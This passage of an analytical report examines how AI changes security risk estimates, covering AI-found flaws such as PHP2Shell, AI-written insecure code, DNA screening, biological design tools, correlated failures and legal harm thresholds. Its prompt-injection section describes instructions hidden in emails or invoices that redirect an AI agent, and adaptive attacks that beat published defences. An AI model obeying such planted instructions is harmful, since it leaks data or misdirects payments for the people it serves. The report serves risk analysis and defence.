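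The most careful public assessment is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which treats the two skills separately. To measure exploit writing, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some earlier comparisons had rated the two models equal, partly because they used an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on several tests.

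The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April 2026, and 262% more in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, so people were also searching much harder. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The security start-up AISLE claims that even some small models with downloadable weights can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities.

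Curl, a widely used library for transferring data, provides the best evidence that the older tools were already good. Its maintainers had reportedly checked it with several AI tools before Mythos Preview examined it. The new model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it found more than the earlier tools had. By contrast, Anthropic reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Curl may have had few flaws left to find.

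The gain in exploit writing also helps with finding flaws, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws may be fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious, both of which save time for the people who fix the flaws.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language used by about 70% of websites. Two of its flaws, which researchers named PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run commands on a web server without a password. The flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade, according to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026).

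The maintainers had known about one of the flaws since an outside audit in 2024. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that work on a fix repeatedly stalled because every remedy they considered had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs, and because nobody knew how an attacker could use the flaw to run commands. In terms of the chain above, people had already found the flaw, but the probability of turning it into an attack seemed close to zero.

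That changed in the summer of 2026, when the security firm Calif began auditing PHP as part of OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme (Barnes, 2026, *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*). Calif soon asked the PHP Foundation for an urgent meeting because it had a working exploit. AI therefore helped most with exploitation, the step that had made the flaw look harmless.

The foundation planned to give patches to the largest web hosts before telling the public, but details leaked early, according to *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026). The public patches came out on 21 October. OpenAI said that AI had found the flaws before attackers did, according to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026). But on 17 October Amazon had detected an attempt to exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*).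 Whittaker suggests that a few skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently.

Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, and attempts to exploit the flaws rose quickly once the patches were out (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). By the morning of 26 October, a laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 malicious requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Successful attacks were much rarer. A researcher at Perplexity recorded 35 on decoy servers he had made easy to attack. Palo Alto Networks withdrew a statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency.

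Three days later, there were confirmed victims. Greig (2026) reports in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that the security firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks. Another firm, Dream, described a campaign that had compromised 24 firewalls, mostly on 23 and 24 October. Two of the firewalls appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Dream attributed the campaign to a Chinese group because of its language, tools and use of Chinese AI models. It also found that the attackers had installed Claude Code. Jones (2026) calls the campaign AI-enabled in *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell*.

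These numbers don't give a single value for vulnerability. Dividing the handful of successes by 50,000 requests doesn't give a reliable success rate for attacks, because one attacker can send thousands of requests, and different organisations counted the requests and the successes. The rate was much higher in the firewall campaign, where the attackers narrowed about 19,000 firewalls to 240 that suited their exploit, and Dream found 24 compromised, or one in ten. An attacker who can choose targets has a higher chance of success than the average across all targets.

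The flaws' severity rating of 9.2 out of 10 could not have predicted this outcome, because it is not a probability. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The absence of mass attacks doesn't settle that question, because it has at least two explanations: the flaws were difficult to exploit, and defenders patched or disconnected many servers before attackers had a reliable method. The security firm Trail of Bits said it had built an exploit that worked on standard configurations, but didn't release it. If others had published a similar exploit in the first week, the outcome might have been much worse.

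### Text that acts as an instruction

A company that puts a language model into a product can create a new vulnerability. An ordinary program keeps its instructions separate from the data it processes, but a language model receives both as text and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an attacker hides an instruction in an email, web page or document that the model will read.

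Suppose the company from the earlier examples lets an AI agent read invoices and prepare payments. A criminal could send an invoice containing a hidden instruction to change the supplier's bank details. Before the company installed the agent, that text would have had no effect on any of its software.

A model has already created a vulnerability in a major product. In June 2025, the security firm Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and files. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that would make Copilot leak private data, even if the recipient didn't click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

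Developers have since made such attacks harder. When Anthropic tested a version of Claude that operates a web browser in August 2025, planted instructions succeeded in 23.6% of cases without special safeguards and in 11.2% with them. In November, it reported a rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5. But low rates can depend on how hard the testers try. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero. They adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

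Even a true rate of 1% can matter when attempts cost almost nothing. If criminals sent 1,000 invoices containing malicious instructions and the agent followed 1% of them, ten attacks would work. The company should compare this rate with that of the clerk the agent replaces, since people also fall for forged invoices. The weakness is new, but the added risk is only the difference between the two rates. The comparison is less favourable to the agent if every company uses the same model, because a trick that works on one copy will probably work on the others.

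A company can limit the weakness without making the model more reliable. If the agent can read invoices but cannot change bank details, an instruction to change them will fail even if the model follows it.

### Code written by AI

Models can also write flaws into new software. For its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*, Veracode, a company that sells code-security tools, tested more than 100 models on 80 programming tasks. It chose tasks where a known type of flaw was likely, and 45% of the code contained one. Newer and larger models wrote working code more often, but their code was no safer.

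These exercises were short, whereas *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 200 requests for new features from real open-source projects. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4 produced working code for 61% of the requests and code that was both working and secure for 10.5%, so about five in six of its working solutions had a security flaw.

Neither result shows that AI writes less secure code than people do. Zhao and colleagues chose requests for which human programmers had written flawed code, so the humans had failed every one by design. Both studies also tested models that developers have since replaced. In ordinary work, a second model may review the code before anyone uses it.

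The amount of code matters as much as its quality. If AI halves the number of flaws per thousand lines but a company now writes ten times as much code, it will have five times as many flaws. People who could not program before can now publish applications, and they may not know what to check. A flaw in one of these applications is new in the strict sense, because the application would not exist without AI.

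### Checks that people used to do

A company may also remove a defence because AI seems to have made it unnecessary. Suppose software misses 5% of forged payment requests, and a clerk who independently reviews the requests it passes misses 10% of the remaining forgeries. Together they let through 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5%, of forgeries. If the company reassigns the clerk, 5% get through, ten times as many. The same 5% get through if the clerk stays but approves whatever the software has passed.

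People can also lose the skill that made them a useful check. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied this at four Polish medical centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the months before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study did not assign patients at random, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall.

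The result matters for security even though no attacker was involved, because an attacker may be able to disable or deceive the AI. The organisation then depends on people who have had little recent practice. An analyst who assumes staff can take over at their old level of skill will underestimate the vulnerability.

### Screening orders for DNA

AI can also weaken a defence from outside. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen each order for similarity to known dangerous sequences. AI can now design proteins that may work like a known dangerous one but have a different sequence, so the software may miss them.

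In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025), a team led by Microsoft used AI to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern and ran them through four screening tools. The team worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins. The tools recognised the natural versions well but did not reliably detect the redesigned ones.

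The researchers worked with the tools' developers on a patch before publishing the results. After the patch, the tools detected about 97% of the variants that computer predictions rated most likely to keep their original function. Those predictions may be wrong in either direction, so the remaining 3% is not the probability that a harmful order would get through. Someone who passed screening would also still have to do the laboratory work that most novices in the trials failed to complete.

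The screening software became vulnerable because design tools improved, not because the software changed. It had been adequate for the sequences people could realistically design when its developers wrote it. Any defence that works by recognising known threats can lose effectiveness in this way, so a test result from one year is a poor guide to its performance the next.

### Fixing flaws and proving their absence

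The same abilities can lower vulnerability. Attackers cannot use any of the 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox against an updated browser, and a single patch protects every user who installs it. Fixing a flaw is particularly valuable if attackers would soon have found it anyway.

Formal verification can show that a program has no flaws of a particular kind, which searching for flaws can never do. It uses a mathematical proof, checked by a computer, that the program has a stated property. Formal verification used to be extremely slow, and proving the seL4 operating system kernel correct took 20 person-years.

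A language model can speed this up by writing the proofs, and the checking program rejects any that contain a mistake. For example, a proof might show that a single-threaded program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

The proof wouldn't cover longer inputs, programs that run several threads at once, or other kinds of flaw. But under its stated conditions, it would reduce the probability of one type of failure to zero, which no amount of testing can do. The overall effect depends on what other routes an attacker has. In the earlier example of a network with two ways in, removing every software flaw would lower the chance of entry only from 0.8 to 0.6, because attackers could still get in using deceptive messages.

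### Who gets the model first, and how fast fixes arrive

Whether AI raises or lowers vulnerability overall depends largely on timing. If defenders get a better model first, they can remove flaws before attackers find them. Project Glasswing is based on this idea, but the head start may be short, because the best downloadable models trail closed ones by only a few months. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was accelerating cyber threats. According to *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), the agencies believe such capabilities can no longer be kept from malicious users.

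A head start also has no effect until the fixes reach users. Thousands of flaws can be found in a few weeks, much faster than most projects can repair them. Whittaker notes that the PHP Foundation receives more and more bug reports while its number of contributors stays about the same.

Publishing a patch also helps attackers, because they can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview can write exploits for flaws that are known but not yet widely patched. This gives users less time to install a fix.

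Suppose ten serious flaws a year affect the company's payment system, and the company takes 20 days to install each patch. If attackers need 30 days to write an exploit, the patch is always installed first, and the probability that an attempt succeeds stays at 0.2. If AI cuts their time to two days, the company is exposed for 18 days per flaw, or about half the year if the periods don't overlap. If attempts succeed with probability 0.5 during those periods, the average probability over the year rises to about 0.35, and the expected annual loss rises from $1 million to about $1.75 million. The expected loss would approach $2.5 million a year if attackers waited for exposed periods.

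| Time to write an exploit | Time to install a patch | Days exposed per year | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 20 days | 0 | $1 million |
| 2 days | 20 days | 180 | About $1.75 million |
| 2 days | 2 days | 0 | $1 million |

In the last row, the attackers are as fast as in the second, but the company now patches quickly enough to keep up. AI can help by testing patches and installing them automatically. Anthropic says patched software is already reaching users much more quickly. But installing patches in a hurry can break working systems, so many companies wait.

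A patch may also be incomplete. *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported that in November 2026 a related PHP flaw reopened the route that the October fixes had closed. Some systems will never get a patch. Many servers run outdated versions of PHP, and manufacturers no longer support some of the firewalls and other devices that contain it. On unpatchable systems, a model that finds flaws can only make a successful attack more likely until the owner replaces or disconnects the equipment.

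## Whether a model can create or enlarge the impact

A criminal who steals $50 million from the company's payment system causes the same loss with or without a language model, so analysts often assume that AI does not change the impact term. Walsh assumed this for biological attacks. Anterola and colleagues assumed it for all ten of their cyber pathways, although their general formula allows the harm per success to change.

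### Why estimates hold impact fixed

The assumption is made partly for convenience. AISI's simulated network tests whether an AI model can complete an attack, but it doesn't measure what the attack would cost a real victim. Experts also find that cost harder to judge than the probability of an attack succeeding. When Murray and colleagues asked nine specialists how AI would change ransomware attacks on small firms, their estimates of quantities such as damage varied much more than their estimates of probabilities, and the disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed one, while a loss has no such limit.

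Rare, very large losses make the average even harder to estimate. Suppose 999 attacks in 1,000 cost $1 million each and the other costs $1 billion. The true average is about $2 million, but a researcher who studies 100 attacks has a 90% chance of missing the large one and concluding that the average is $1 million. Murray and colleagues think damage per attack probably follows this kind of pattern, and suggest modelling the extreme losses separately.

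Holding impact fixed is reasonable for a narrowly defined attack on a particular target, but less so for a category such as ransomware. Ransomware victims range from dentists to oil companies, and AI may change which of them criminals attack. Murray and colleagues found no clear signs that AI would let ransomware groups move on to larger victims. They estimated that more groups would attack small firms but hardly any more would attack large ones.

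If AI mainly adds attacks on small firms, the average impact can fall even as the total harm rises. If 50 successful attacks on small firms cost $1 million each and 50 on large firms cost $10 million each, the average is $5.5 million and the total is $550 million. If AI doubles the number of successful attacks on small firms, the average falls to $4 million and the total rises to $600 million.

A modest change in impact can matter a lot because it applies to every successful attack, including those that would have happened anyway. Anterola and colleagues estimated that AI would add $67.9 billion a year to a baseline of $500 billion. If AI also raised the harm per success by 10% for all attackers, the total added harm would be about $125 billion a year. They have no evidence for or against such a rise.

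### One operator, many targets

AI agents can let one person attack many organisations at once, as when one operator broke into nine Mexican government agencies. Whether this is a larger threat or a larger impact depends on what the analyst counts as an attempt. Murray and colleagues distinguish a campaign, which may reach hundreds or thousands of potential victims, from an attack, which has only one.

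Suppose an operator used to break into four companies a year, causing $1 million of harm at each, and AI agents raise the number to 40. An analyst who counts attacks will record ten times as many attempts. An analyst who treats each year's campaign as a single attempt will record ten times the impact. Both get $40 million a year, but anyone who multiplies both terms by ten will get $400 million.

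Scale also increases the impact on each victim if the victims need the same help. If the 40 break-ins happen on the same day, and the available specialists can help ten companies at a time and need five days for each group, the companies wait an average of 7.5 days for help. If each day of waiting costs $100,000, the average loss rises from $1 million to $1.75 million, and the total from $40 million to $70 million.

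### Less time to respond

Many attacks do more harm the longer they continue. Until the attacker has taken or destroyed everything within reach, the loss is roughly

Impact = damage per hour × hours until someone stops the attack

An intruder who causes $50,000 of damage an hour for 20 hours costs the victim $1 million. An AI agent that attacks twice as fast causes $2 million of damage in the same time. If the victim's own AI tools cut the response time to five hours, that loss falls to $500,000. But a faster response does not reduce the loss if the attacker can finish in the first hour.

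Some evidence suggests that defenders benefit in this way. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, which covers 600 organisations, found that those using AI and automation extensively in their security work lost $1.9 million less per breach, on average, than those using none. They also identified and contained breaches 80 days sooner. The comparison wasn't randomised, and organisations that can afford such tools may be better protected in other ways. IBM's category also includes ordinary automation, so the result doesn't show how much of the saving comes from language models.

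Speed is more dangerous when a hasty response could itself do the harm. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of an American missile attack was false. The Federation of American Scientists argues that military AI could leave people in his position less time to check. Under time pressure they may defer to the system, and leaders may fear that a delay will look like weakness. A missile strike launched by mistake can't be undone. Faster analysis could also give leaders more time to think, if they use the time saved to check. The Federation doesn't measure either effect.

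### Many organisations failing together

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the largest US companies lost $5.4 billion. No attacker was involved and the fault was in ordinary software, but organisations that all rely on one AI model could also fail together because of an outage, a bad update, or a trick that works on every copy of the model.

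Suppose 100 companies each have a 1% chance a year of an AI failure that costs $12 million. The expected loss for the group is $12 million a year, whether or not the failures are related. If each company uses a different model and the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is about one in 13 million. If they all use the same model and any failure affects all of them at once, the group has a 1% chance each year of losing $1.2 billion.

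So correlation can replace frequent small losses with an occasional disaster without changing the expected loss. In practice it will often raise the expected loss too, because organisations that fail together are less able to help each other. A hospital whose systems fail can send patients to another hospital, unless that one has failed as well. On the other hand, a shared provider can repair every customer's system at once, and may have better engineers than any customer could afford.

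### Dependence on an AI service

AI can create an impact where there was none, even if attackers become no more capable. If nobody relies on a service, its failure does no harm and the impact is exactly zero, which is rare for any term in the equation. The impact becomes positive once an organisation can't do its work without the service.

Suppose a retailer's staff handle all its orders. An AI service that the retailer doesn't use fails for two days a year, which costs the retailer nothing. The retailer then moves its orders to the service and dismisses the staff. Each day of failure now costs it $500,000 in lost sales, so its expected loss rises from zero to $1 million a year, even though the service is no less reliable than before.

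The retailer may still have made a good decision. If the service saves $3 million a year in wages, the retailer gains $2 million overall. If staff absences used to cost $200,000 a year in lost sales, the added risk is $800,000. The retailer could also spend $300,000 a year on a small team to handle half the orders during a failure. That would reduce the expected loss by $500,000, for a net gain of $200,000.

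| Arrangement | Cost of a day's AI failure | Expected loss from AI failures per year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff handle all orders | $0 | $0 |
| AI service handles all orders | $500,000 | $1 million |
| AI service with a small backup team | $250,000 | $500,000 |

The Federation of American Scientists warns that this kind of impact tends to grow unnoticed, because people who lose skills by relying on AI then rely on it more. The backup team in the example would need regular practice to remain useful.

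The AI service itself depends on data centres, undersea cables and a steady supply of power. An attack on a power grid could disable an army's AI-based surveillance without altering the software. The Federation notes that data centres have also become targets in war. Governments that rent computing from commercial providers may also find in a crisis that nobody has decided whether military or civilian customers get priority.

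### Harms worse than existing means allow

All the harms so far are of familiar kinds. A more serious possibility is that AI increases the worst harm anyone could cause. This concern centres on biology. Anterola and colleagues cite a distinction that the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink drew in 2023 between language models and biological design tools. Language models mainly make existing knowledge easier to obtain and use. Biological design tools are AI models trained on data such as protein structures or genetic sequences. They help design biological molecules, so they might yield agents that don't yet exist.

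A language model that helps more people use a known agent raises threat or vulnerability, but the impact of each attack stays within the range of harm that agent can already cause. The Belfer Center at Harvard considers this lowering of barriers the most immediate misuse risk. A biological design tool could add a scenario with a much greater impact. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* describes a sophisticated attacker who uses such tools to make an agent more dangerous than any in nature. The result could be as damaging as COVID-19 or much worse.

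In 2025 RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published an index of biological AI tools. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, the researchers found 1,107 tools in 76 countries. Developers had released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before.

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* assessed in detail 57 of the most advanced of 1,107 tools. It rated 13 "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning the tool should be examined more closely. Several of the Red tools could help predict mutations that let a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Because the 57 were among the most advanced, the share of Red tools among all 1,107 is probably much lower than 13 in 57. The ratings are also ordinal, so they do not measure the probability of an attack or the number of deaths.

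Of the tools rated as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open, so anyone could download and modify them. A tool's potential for misuse did not correlate with how freely its developers shared it. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, points out that many of these tools need only modest computing power, so controls on advanced chips may not restrict their use. Safety measures designed for chatbots, such as refusing harmful requests, are also poorly suited to these tools.

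The evidence that design tools have increased the maximum possible harm is much weaker. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* found no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen from start to finish and researchers confirmed that it worked. In the closest result, researchers used AI to generate complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of them worked in the laboratory. That is a large step beyond designing single proteins, but the review stresses that a new sequence is not necessarily dangerous. An agent capable of causing a catastrophe would need several harmful properties at once, and each is a separate technical problem.

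Researchers disagree about how much AI tools for biology add to the risk of an attack. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) judged that ESM3, a protein design model with a freely available version, could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, though they call this judgement subjective. But Peppin and colleagues (2025) thought such tools were unlikely to increase the real risk. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* describes the ceiling of harm from advanced AI in biology as poorly understood, so any number for it would be a guess.

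The distinction between language models and biological design tools is also becoming less sharp. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that agents based on language models can carry out the first steps of using biological tools. If agents also become good at the later steps, a language model could let people without specialist training do whatever the design tools make possible.

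The same tools can reduce impact by speeding up the response to an outbreak. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used protein models to predict which variants would escape immunity and to accelerate work on vaccines and treatments. More recently, a team used AI to design more stable versions of a protein from the H5N1 flu virus, which could help in making vaccines. People die while waiting for a vaccine, and AI shortens only part of that wait because a vaccine must still be tested, manufactured and distributed after it is designed.

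### What the law counts as catastrophic

Some laws on advanced AI now define a catastrophe by the size of its impact. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that an advanced model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Because either outcome is enough, applying the law doesn't require putting a dollar value on deaths and injuries.

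The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as expert-level help with making or releasing a biological weapon. Other examples, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), are cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and escape from the developer's control. The $1.2 billion AI outage in the earlier example would probably not qualify, because an outage isn't conduct of this kind and lost sales may not be damage to property.

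Goodwin adds that the definition excludes risks from publicly accessible information and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. These exclusions are a little like subtracting the baseline, since they remove harm that could have happened without the model. They may be hard to apply when a model contributes mainly by gathering scattered public facts and explaining how to use them.

An expected annual loss and a single-incident limit measure different things, and either can be high while the other is low.

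| Hypothetical case | Incidents per year | Harm per incident | Expected harm per year | Does one incident exceed the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small online frauds | 1 million | $2,000 | $2 billion | No |
| Destruction of a power grid | 0.001 | $20 billion | $20 million | Yes |
| Biological attack | 0.001 | 10,000 deaths | 10 deaths | Yes |

The frauds cost 100 times as much per year as the attack on the grid, but no single fraud comes near $1 billion. Most of the crimes behind the $67.9 billion estimate also cost far less than $1 billion each.

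To compare a risk with the legal limit, an analyst needs the chance that one incident will exceed it. For rare attacks, this is approximately

Yearly chance of a catastrophe = attempts per year × probability of success × probability that the harm exceeds the limit, given success

With 0.1 attempts a year, a 0.2 chance of success and a 5% chance that a success exceeds the limit, the result is 0.001 a year, or once in 1,000 years. The average impact doesn't appear in this formula, so an analyst who has estimated only the average can't use the formula. The phrase "foreseeable and material" also sets no minimum yearly chance for the law to apply.

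Whether harm reaches the bill's limits also depends on what counts as one incident. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that an earlier draft of the California bill set the limit at 100 people and referred to a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Under that wording, a criminal who used AI to steal $2 million from each of 600 firms could have passed the $1 billion limit, but a lawyer could argue that the final wording makes these 600 separate incidents.

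New York has moved its harm thresholds closer to California's. Its RAISE Act originally set them at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended version uses more than 50 people or more than $1 billion. The governor signed the amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both states mainly require developers to publish information and report incidents, and neither sets limits on releasing a model.

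The EU's AI Act decides which models face its strictest duties partly by what they can do and how much computation went into training them. These criteria may leave out the tools most likely to increase the maximum possible harm. Qureshi and colleagues note that the developers of ESM3 used about ten times the computation at which the European Commission's guidelines suggest treating a model as general-purpose. But the guidelines also expect such a model to generate language, and ESM3 generates proteins. They conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present.

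## When multiplying the terms misleads

Multiplying threat, vulnerability and impact gives a correct expected loss only if each number is a real quantity, a zero means something cannot happen, and the estimate of each term accounts for the others. Estimates of harm from AI can easily fail to meet these conditions, and some analysts have stopped multiplying the terms.

### Adding the terms instead

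Anthropic adds the terms instead of multiplying them in its AI Risk Enablement Score, which has three parts and a maximum of 100 points. Guru and colleagues used it to score the 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity.

| Part | Points | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0 to 35 | Clear intent, technical skill, warnings from threat intelligence, efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0 to 35 | The model's capacity to enable the requested harm, and an interface that can automate actions |
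| Impact | 0 to 30 | The actual or potential consequences of AI's involvement |

"Vulnerability" here has the unusual meaning of how much help the AI model can give, not how likely an attempt is to succeed. The score doesn't include the victim's defences.

Some of the points depend on judgement, such as those for technical skill, which Claude grades from each user's prompts and tools. When Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score, the six highest accounts stayed in the same order, and the ranking of all 832 barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means identical order).

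Guru and colleagues add the terms instead of multiplying them so that the score remains useful when one is missing or unclear. They give two examples. In the first, an inexperienced user experimenting with an AI coding agent accidentally produces a working exploit that could spread from computer to computer. The user has no clear intent, so the product would be zero even though the model has produced something dangerous. In the second, a user with obvious malicious intent builds working malware, but investigators find no victim. Impact is then zero, so the product is too, even though this is when the company would most like to step in.

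The two rules can rank the same accounts differently. Suppose that an investigator rates each term from 0 to 1:

| Account | Threat | Vulnerability | Impact | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous exploit, no clear intent | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Moderate on every term | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.216 |

The first account ranks above the second when the investigator averages the ratings, but below it when they multiply them. Anthropic's weights also rank the first account higher, by 65 points to 60.

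Guru and colleagues acknowledge that adding the terms produces a score that does not predict whether an attack will succeed. The score measures how much attention a case deserves, and it is a poor guide to the value of a safeguard. If a new filter removes 20 points' worth of the model's help, it lowers a curious student's score by as much as a spy's. But the expected harm the filter prevents depends on how frequent and damaging attacks would otherwise be, and is zero where nobody would have attacked.

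A weighted sum can also let one term decide the ranking. In its 2010 review, the National Research Council concluded that the formula for homeland security grants weighted population so heavily that population nearly became a substitute for risk.

### Missing evidence is not a zero

In both of Anthropic's cases, the zero stands for something investigators have not seen. The inexperienced user might later decide to use the exploit, sell it or release it by accident. The malware in the second case has no known victim, but impact in the equation means the harm that would follow if an attempt succeeded. That harm could be very large even if nobody has tried yet.

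Replacing the zero with a small probability corrects the product. Suppose there is a 2% chance that someone releases the exploit within a year, a 50% chance that it then spreads, and $500 million of damage if it spreads. The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.5 × $500 million, or $5 million. A determined fraudster who makes ten attempts a year, succeeds half the time and steals $100,000 each time causes an expected loss of $500,000. The product now ranks the exploit first, as the sum did, and also shows that its expected loss is ten times as large.

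The small probability is hard to choose. With a 0.1% chance of release, the expected loss from the exploit would be $250,000, and the fraudster would rank first. Adding the terms doesn't remove this uncertainty, but only caps the effect of an unknown intent at 35 points. That may be enough to decide which of several hundred accounts to look at first, but the investigator will need the probability to decide how much to spend on the case.

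### Scores from one to five

*New risk assessment model* (Riedman, 2026) uses floods to show how organisations that multiply ratings from 1 to 5 can give very different risks the same score. A stream floods every spring, but a wall protects the property behind it, so the ratings are 5 for threat, 1 for vulnerability and 1 for impact. Asheville, North Carolina, is 300 miles inland and, before Hurricane Helene, had not had a major flood for more than a century. Riedman rates it 1 for threat, 1 for vulnerability because it had no history of flood damage, and 5 for impact. Both places score 5, but Helene stalled over the mountains and devastated Asheville.

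Riedman proposes squaring the impact rating. The property behind the wall still scores 5, while Asheville scores 1 × 1 × 5², or 25, and the maximum possible score rises from 125 to 625.

Part of the problem, however, is in the ratings. A city without flood defences is highly vulnerable if a flood comes. Asheville had little history of damage because floods were rare, which the threat rating already reflects. If its vulnerability were 5, the ordinary product would be 25 without any squaring. Conversely, if the wall really stops every flood, vulnerability is zero, but a scale from 1 to 5 has no zero.

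Nor is it always wrong for a frequent small loss and a rare large one to tie, since they can have the same expected value. Whether two risks should tie depends on how much each step on the scale is worth, which the ratings don't show. Suppose that every step, on all three scales, means ten times as much:

| Ratings (threat, vulnerability, impact) | Product | Product with impact squared | Actual expected loss, relative to (1, 1, 1) |
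|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 2 | 10 | 20 | 100,000 |
| 1, 1, 5 | 5 | 25 | 10,000 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 16 | 1,000 |

The ordinary product wrongly puts the third risk above the second. Squaring fixes that but wrongly puts the second risk above the first. Adding the ratings gives the right order, with totals of 8, 7 and 6. Each step on this scale is a factor of ten, so adding the ratings is equivalent to multiplying the quantities they represent. Adding could give the wrong order if the steps were unequal, and Anthropic's points are not based on a factor-of-ten scale.

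Squaring also includes a value judgement. When impact is measured in deaths, one disaster that kills 100 people counts 100 times as much as 100 accidents that kill one person each. Some people think a single disaster is worse, but an organisation that believes this should say so openly and decide how much worse, rather than accept whatever weighting the formula happens to produce.

Ratings can look more exact than they are. The National Research Council found that DHS officials gave a high metal fence with barbed wire a protection index of 71 and a six-foot wooden fence an index of 13. Nobody at the department could tell the council whether the ratio between these numbers had any meaning. Another DHS tool repeatedly weighted and multiplied experts' ratings from 1 to 5 to produce threat ratings with four significant figures.

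### Terms that rise and fall together

Multiplying can give the wrong answer even when the terms are real quantities. Cox (2008) points out in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that the formula does not adjust for correlations among its terms. Two terms are positively correlated if they tend to be high together. An understaffed hospital, for instance, may be both easier to break into and slower to recover.

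Suppose that two targets each face one attempt a year, and that impact is measured on a scale where 1 is the worst harm. An analyst thinks target A's vulnerability and impact are either both 1 or both 0, with equal probability. At target B, both terms are 0.6. A's vulnerability and impact each average 0.5, and multiplying these averages gives 0.25. The product for B is 0.36, so B seems to be the greater risk.

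But A has a 50% chance of losing 1 and a 50% chance of losing nothing, so its true expected loss is 0.5. A is the greater risk. The general rule, where V is vulnerability and I is impact, is

Average of (V × I) = (average of V × average of I) + covariance of V and I

The covariance measures how much vulnerability and impact vary together. For target A it is 0.25, which is the amount by which the product of averages understates the expected loss. If A's vulnerability were 1 whenever its impact was 0, and 0 whenever its impact was 1, the covariance would be −0.25 and the expected loss would be zero. The same averages are therefore consistent with any expected loss from 0 to 0.5.

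RAND's 2005 equation avoids this error if analysts use it as written, because its impact term is the average damage in attacks that succeed. At target A, half of all attempts succeed and each success does damage of 1, which gives the correct answer of 0.5. The error occurs when separate teams estimate average vulnerability and average impact, and someone multiplies the results.

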